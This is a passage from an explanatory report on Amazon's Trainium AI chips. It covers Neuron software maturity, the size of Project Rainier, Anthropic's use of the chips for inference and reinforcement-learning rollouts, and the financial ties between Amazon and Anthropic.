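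Trainium3's delay before the first token of an answer still needs work, according to Chen and colleagues.

### Software as a cost

Most AI developers write for CUDA, NVIDIA's software for its GPUs. To move to Trainium, they have to adapt their programs to Neuron, AWS's software for its chips, and paying engineers to do this adds to the cost.

In December 2024 Patel and colleagues reported that customers of Amazon's previous AI chips, Trainium1 and Inferentia2, had run into many software bugs. They expected Trainium2 to be a major improvement but called it unproven for training, and thought most of the chips would run finished models instead. Running a finished model requires less from the software because the model's design rarely changes. Researchers who train models try many designs, and each may need functions that the software doesn't yet support.

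*Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* (Chen and Patel, 2026) explains why the older Neuron software was hard to use. Most researchers write in PyTorch, a programming framework that normally runs each operation as soon as the program reaches it. This "eager" mode makes mistakes easy to find. Neuron relied on an add-on called PyTorch/XLA, which collected operations into a large graph before running them. Neuron also lacked PyTorch's standard tools for dividing work among chips. Developers had to add special markers throughout their code and, in effect, relearn how to write a training program.

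AWS has since replaced this with TorchNeuron, which supports eager mode and the standard tools. In theory, most programs now only need to name "neuron" instead of "cuda" as the device. Chen and Patel used it on Trainium3 for a couple of weeks and found it great to work with, though they ran into a couple of bugs. They rate Neuron's profiler, which shows where a program spends its time, well above NVIDIA's and AMD's. But they consider the software as a whole "nowhere close" to CUDA in maturity.

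How the chip's cores appear to programmers is another obstacle. In December 2025, SemiAnalysis reported that Trainium3 software would at first present cores individually or in pairs, which suits expert engineers at Amazon and Anthropic. Most researchers prefer to treat eight cores as one unit, which AWS did not plan to support until mid-2026.

The cost of adapting software matters most to small customers. Over 90 days, one UltraServer costs about $309,000, $71,000 less than the same peak FP8 compute on an NVL72. A few months of engineering work could easily use up that saving. A customer with 100 UltraServers would save about $7.1 million over the same period, and much of the engineering work would be the same as for one UltraServer.

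## Project Rainier and Anthropic's use of Trainium2

Project Rainier is the cluster of Trn2 UltraServers that AWS built for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. When AWS announced the project in December 2024, it promised "hundreds of thousands" of Trainium2 chips, and Patel and colleagues put the number at 400,000. On 29 October 2025, Amazon declared the cluster fully operational, with nearly 500,000 chips. Six months later, Anthropic said it was using more than one million Trainium2 chips.

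### The cluster, the campus and the total

The jump from 500,000 to one million doesn't mean that Rainier doubled in size. Press reports often mix up three things:

- **Project Rainier** is the cluster. Amazon gave its size as nearly half a million chips in October 2025 and repeated that figure in April 2026.
- **The Indiana campus**, in St. Joseph County, is one of several Rainier sites. AWS also uses it for other servers.
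- **Anthropic's total use** is all the Trainium2 capacity it rents from AWS, inside and outside Rainier. This is the figure that passed one million.

Some of the confusion dates from the day the cluster opened. Amazon wrote that it expected Claude to be on more than one million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025. In the Semafor article *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude*, Albergotti (2025) reported that Claude was already running on one million, all of them part of Rainier. The article attributes figures of roughly a gigawatt of power and 1,300 exaflops of compute to Ron Diamant, the head architect of Trainium. A million chips at 1.3 petaflops each in dense FP8 make exactly 1,300 exaflops (an exaflop is a thousand petaflops), so Diamant was probably describing all of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips, or the size AWS expected Rainier to reach.

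Amazon also mistakenly describes Rainier as connecting "tens of thousands" of UltraServers, but 500,000 chips fill only about 7,800, and even a million would fill only about 15,600.

### Where the chips are

Amazon says Rainier is spread across multiple US data centres, but the account of its opening names only the Indiana site. Albergotti adds Pennsylvania and Mississippi, citing an unnamed person familiar with the project. A total of three states is consistent with a September 2025 report by Ontiveros and colleagues that AWS was finishing three campuses for Anthropic with more than 1.3 gigawatts (GW) of capacity for computers.

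The Indiana campus had seven buildings in December 2024, according to Patel and colleagues. Each could supply 65 megawatts (MW) to its computers, for a total of 455 MW. AWS planned nine more buildings, which would bring the total to 1,040 MW. Patel and colleagues estimated that cooling and other overheads would add 10 to 15% to these figures. They also expected AWS to put ordinary cloud servers and NVIDIA Blackwell systems on the campus, so one can't calculate the number of Trainium2 chips from its power capacity alone.

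Northern Indiana's climate suits air-cooled machines. Amazon says its data centres there will use no water for cooling from October to March, and will need it for only a few hours on an average day the rest of the year.

Ontiveros and colleagues expected the largest of the three campuses alone to hold just under a million Trainium2 chips. At 48 kW per UltraServer, a million chips would draw about 750 MW, which the completed Indiana campus could supply. Their forecast was for a full campus, while Amazon's figure of nearly 500,000 chips is for the whole cluster when it opened.

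### How much computing power this is

The table below scales up the figures for one chip or one UltraServer. The bottom two rows show how many of the NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs used in a GB200 NVL72 rack would match the total.

| | Project Rainier | Anthropic's total use |
|---|---|---|
| Trainium2 chips | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Equivalent in UltraServers | about 7,800 | about 15,600 |
| Peak FP8 compute, dense | 650 exaflops | 1,300 exaflops |
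| Estimated power, without cooling | 375 MW | 750 MW |
| Blackwell GPUs with the same FP8 compute | about 130,000 | about 260,000 |
| Blackwell GPUs with the same memory bandwidth | about 180,000 | about 360,000 |

The right-hand column assumes that all of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips are in UltraServers, although some may be in ordinary 16-chip instances. The power estimates help explain Diamant's one-gigawatt figure. With 10 to 15% added for overheads, a million chips would need about 825 to 860 MW, while 500,000 would need less than 500 MW.

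Rainier is therefore equivalent to more Blackwell GPUs for generating text, which depends mainly on memory bandwidth, than for work that depends on arithmetic. It also draws more power, at 375 MW, than the equivalent NVIDIA racks would. At 120 kW per rack, 130,000 Blackwell GPUs would draw about 217 MW and 180,000 about 300 MW.

In December 2024 Patel and colleagues made a less favourable comparison, writing that 400,000 Trainium2 chips have less raw compute than 100,000 GB200s. Whether this is true depends on what counts as one GB200. NVIDIA uses the name for a module that combines one CPU with two Blackwell GPUs, but people in the industry often use it for a single GPU, as Ontiveros and colleagues do.

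- 400,000 Trainium2 chips: about 267 exaflops in dense BF16
- 100,000 Blackwell GPUs: 250 exaflops
- 100,000 two-GPU modules: 500 exaflops

The remark is correct only for the two-GPU modules. Against 100,000 single GPUs, the Trainium2 cluster comes out about 7% ahead.

Patel and colleagues also worried about coordination, a concern that doesn't depend on how the GPUs are counted. In ordinary training, all the chips work on different pieces of text, then add up their corrections to the weights before starting the next step. Adding chips shortens the work they can share but not the time they spend waiting for one another, a limit known as Amdahl's law. This limit affects a cluster of many slower chips more than a cluster of fewer, faster ones, and Rainier's UltraServers have to exchange their corrections over EFA, which is much slower than NeuronLink. Patel and colleagues thought Anthropic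 would need big advances in asynchronous training, in which groups of chips continue without waiting for the rest.

### Training or inference

How much this matters depends on how Anthropic uses the chips. Amazon says that Claude's million chips handle both training and inference (running finished models for users), and Anthropic likewise says it uses them "to train and serve Claude". Amazon's description of the cluster, however, suggests one enormous training job, with all the UltraServers pointed "at the same problem".

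Albergotti reports that most of the chips do inference, and that Anthropic uses some of them for training in the evening and pauses those runs during the day, when more people use Claude. The article gives no source for this, but it is plausible. Anthropic said in April 2026 that rapid growth in demand had made Claude less reliable at peak hours, so it had good reason to prioritize users during the day.

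Ontiveros and colleagues had described a different plan eight weeks before Albergotti's report. They wrote that the three campuses were for training and that Google's chips handled most of Anthropic's inference, though they expected AWS to take over some of that work. Anthropic may have changed its plans as demand grew, or Ontiveros and colleagues may have misjudged the balance.

In the most recent outside account, from October 2026, Chen and Patel write that Anthropic uses Trainium2 and Trainium3 for production inference and for "rollouts" in reinforcement learning. Rollouts are part of training, but the chips do almost the same work for them as for inference.

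In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, such as fixing a bug, and receives a score. The training software then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The model has to write each attempt, called a rollout, one token at a time, as it would for a user, because each token depends on the ones before it.

For the dense 400-billion-weight model in the earlier example, an UltraServer needs at least 2.2 milliseconds to read all the weights for each token, so a single attempt of 10,000 tokens takes at least 22 seconds. Once the attempt is finished, the chips can process all 10,000 tokens together to work out the corrections, and the arithmetic takes only about 0.3 seconds at peak FP8 speed.

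Developers can shorten the average time by generating many attempts at once, just as they do when serving many users. But each attempt has its own working data, which the chips have to read again for every token, so long rollouts still depend heavily on memory bandwidth. Ontiveros and colleagues argue that this is why Trainium2 suited Anthropic, which they considered the most aggressive AI company in expanding reinforcement learning. Trainium2 also compares best with NVIDIA's chips on the cost of memory bandwidth.

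Rollouts also avoid much of the coordination problem. A group of UltraServers with its own copy of the model can work on its attempts without exchanging data with other groups. It only has to send back results and receive new weights from time to time, which is practical even between sites in different states.

The companies' statements that they train Claude on Trainium2 are consistent with all of this, because "training" includes reinforcement learning. They don't establish that Anthropic has used Rainier for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text and the chips have to coordinate closely. Amazon's claim that Rainier provides more than five times the compute Anthropic used to train its previous models doesn't establish this either, because it describes the cluster's capacity, not a particular training run.

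### Which Claude models have used it

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small, fast model that Anthropic released in 2024, is the clearest example of a named model running on Trainium2. At the AWS conference that December, Anthropic announced a Trainium2 version that generated text up to 60% faster than the standard one and was available through Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models. The two versions may also have differed in software and in how many users shared each machine, so the 60% figure doesn't measure how much faster Trainium2 is than another chip.

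Later models have probably run on Trainium2 too. Amazon said in April 2026 that Bedrock, which offers Claude's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models, did most of its inference on Trainium. Amazon didn't say which models ran on which generation of the chip.

The public record is less specific about training. In their accounts of Rainier and the April 2026 agreement, Amazon and Anthropic refer to training "Claude" or "future versions of Claude" but don't name a model that Anthropic trained on Rainier.

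### The money between the two companies

Amazon is both Anthropic's supplier and one of its largest investors. It invested $1.25 billion in September 2023, with an option to raise this to $4 billion. Anthropic committed to using Amazon's AI chips when the partnership expanded in March 2024. Amazon invested another $4 billion that November, and Anthropic named AWS its primary partner for training. Patel and colleagues wrote at the time that Anthropic would in effect return the new investment to Amazon as payment for Rainier.

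The two companies signed a much larger agreement in April 2026. Anthropic committed to spending more than $100 billion on AWS technologies over ten years in return for up to 5 GW of new capacity, roughly six times the power a million Trainium2 chips need. The agreement covers Trainium2, Trainium3, Trainium4 and Amazon's Graviton CPUs, with an option to buy later generations of Trainium. Amazon invested $5 billion immediately and may add up to $20 billion if commercial milestones are met. With the earlier $8 billion, its total investment could reach $33 billion.

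Before Anthropic's stock-market listing, Fortune (2026) reported that the company's latest valuation was $965 billion and named Amazon and Google as the early investors likely to profit most. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the listing documents cap Amazon's stake at 12%, which limits its influence as an owner.

At AWS's public reservation price of $2.235 per chip per hour, a million Trainium2 chips would cost about $4.9 billion a quarter. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute from all its suppliers in the second quarter of 2026, according to the prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Unless Amazon supplied nearly all of that compute, Anthropic must pay much less than the public price. The price comparisons with NVIDIA's machines therefore apply to ordinary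 AWS customers and are little help in estimating Anthropic's costs.

### Anthropic's part in chip design

Anthropic also influences what Amazon builds. Amazon says that engineers from Anthropic and Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip-design division, communicate almost daily about everything from low-level optimisation to the architecture of future chips. Anthropic reports how the chips perform when it trains Claude. Ontiveros and colleagues describe Trainium2 as "converging toward an Anthropic custom-silicon program". In their view, only Google DeepMind has a similar opportunity to design its models and chips together.

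They also say that Anthropic was heavily involved in designing Trainium2. It probably had more influence on the UltraServer and its software than on the chip. A chip takes years to design, and AWS announced Trainium2 in November 2023, only two months after Amazon's first investment in Anthropic. Anthropic has had more time to influence later generations, and Ontiveros and colleagues believe Anthropic was heavily involved in the move from the torus to switches.

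Anthropic's Tom Brown told Semafor that Amazon had also agreed to give Anthropic access to Trainium2's instruction set, the list of basic commands that control a chip. NVIDIA tries to keep this information hidden, so Anthropic had hired engineers who could reverse-engineer it. With the full list, programmers can write faster code for the operations their models use most.

### How far they depend on each other

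Brown also said that designing for more than one kind of chip comes at "a huge cost". Anthropic still spreads its work over Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from NVIDIA and AMD. Forlini reports that Anthropic spent years building software that decides which jobs run on which chips, partly to avoid relying on any one supplier.

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with it and could put their own need for compute first. They could also learn about its business from the capacity it orders. Anthropic has therefore begun leasing data centres that outside partners will run for it, and has agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of NVIDIA-based compute from SpaceX through 2029.

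Anthropic still calls AWS its "primary training and cloud provider", but it has committed more money to Google than to Amazon or Microsoft. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the minimum amounts as $121.3 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. Anthropic owes this money whether or not it uses the capacity. Amazon's share is about a fifth of the $542 billion to $567 billion Anthropic has committed to compute and infrastructure in total.

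Amazon at first depended heavily on Anthropic as a customer for Trainium2. Patel and colleagues wrote in December 2024 that the chip had no other major customers, and nine months later Ontiveros and colleagues still considered Anthropic the only large outside user. That has begun to change. Perloff reports in *Amazon's Nvidia Alternative Starts Winning Over AI Developers* that OpenAI has also committed to renting large amounts of Trainium capacity. Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026) write in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* that Amazon plans to sell Trainium3 chips outside AWS in 2027.

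Anthropic was using most of the Trainium chips in service in early 2026. daily.dev's *An exclusive tour of Amazon’s Trainium lab*, a summary of a TechCrunch article, gives a total of 1.4 million chips over three generations, with Claude running on more than one million Trainium2 chips, or over 70% of the total.

### The latest count

The most recent public count seems to be Anthropic's April 2026 figure of more than one million Trainium2 chips. The number has probably risen since, because Anthropic expected significant new Trainium2 capacity in the second quarter of 2026. It also expected large-scale Trainium3 capacity later in the year, with the two totaling nearly 1 GW by the end of December.

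It is unclear how that gigawatt is divided between the two generations. Press reports on the listing documents describe Anthropic's commitments in dollars, not in numbers of chips. Chen and Patel's account shows that Anthropic was still using Trainium2 alongside Trainium3 in October 2026.
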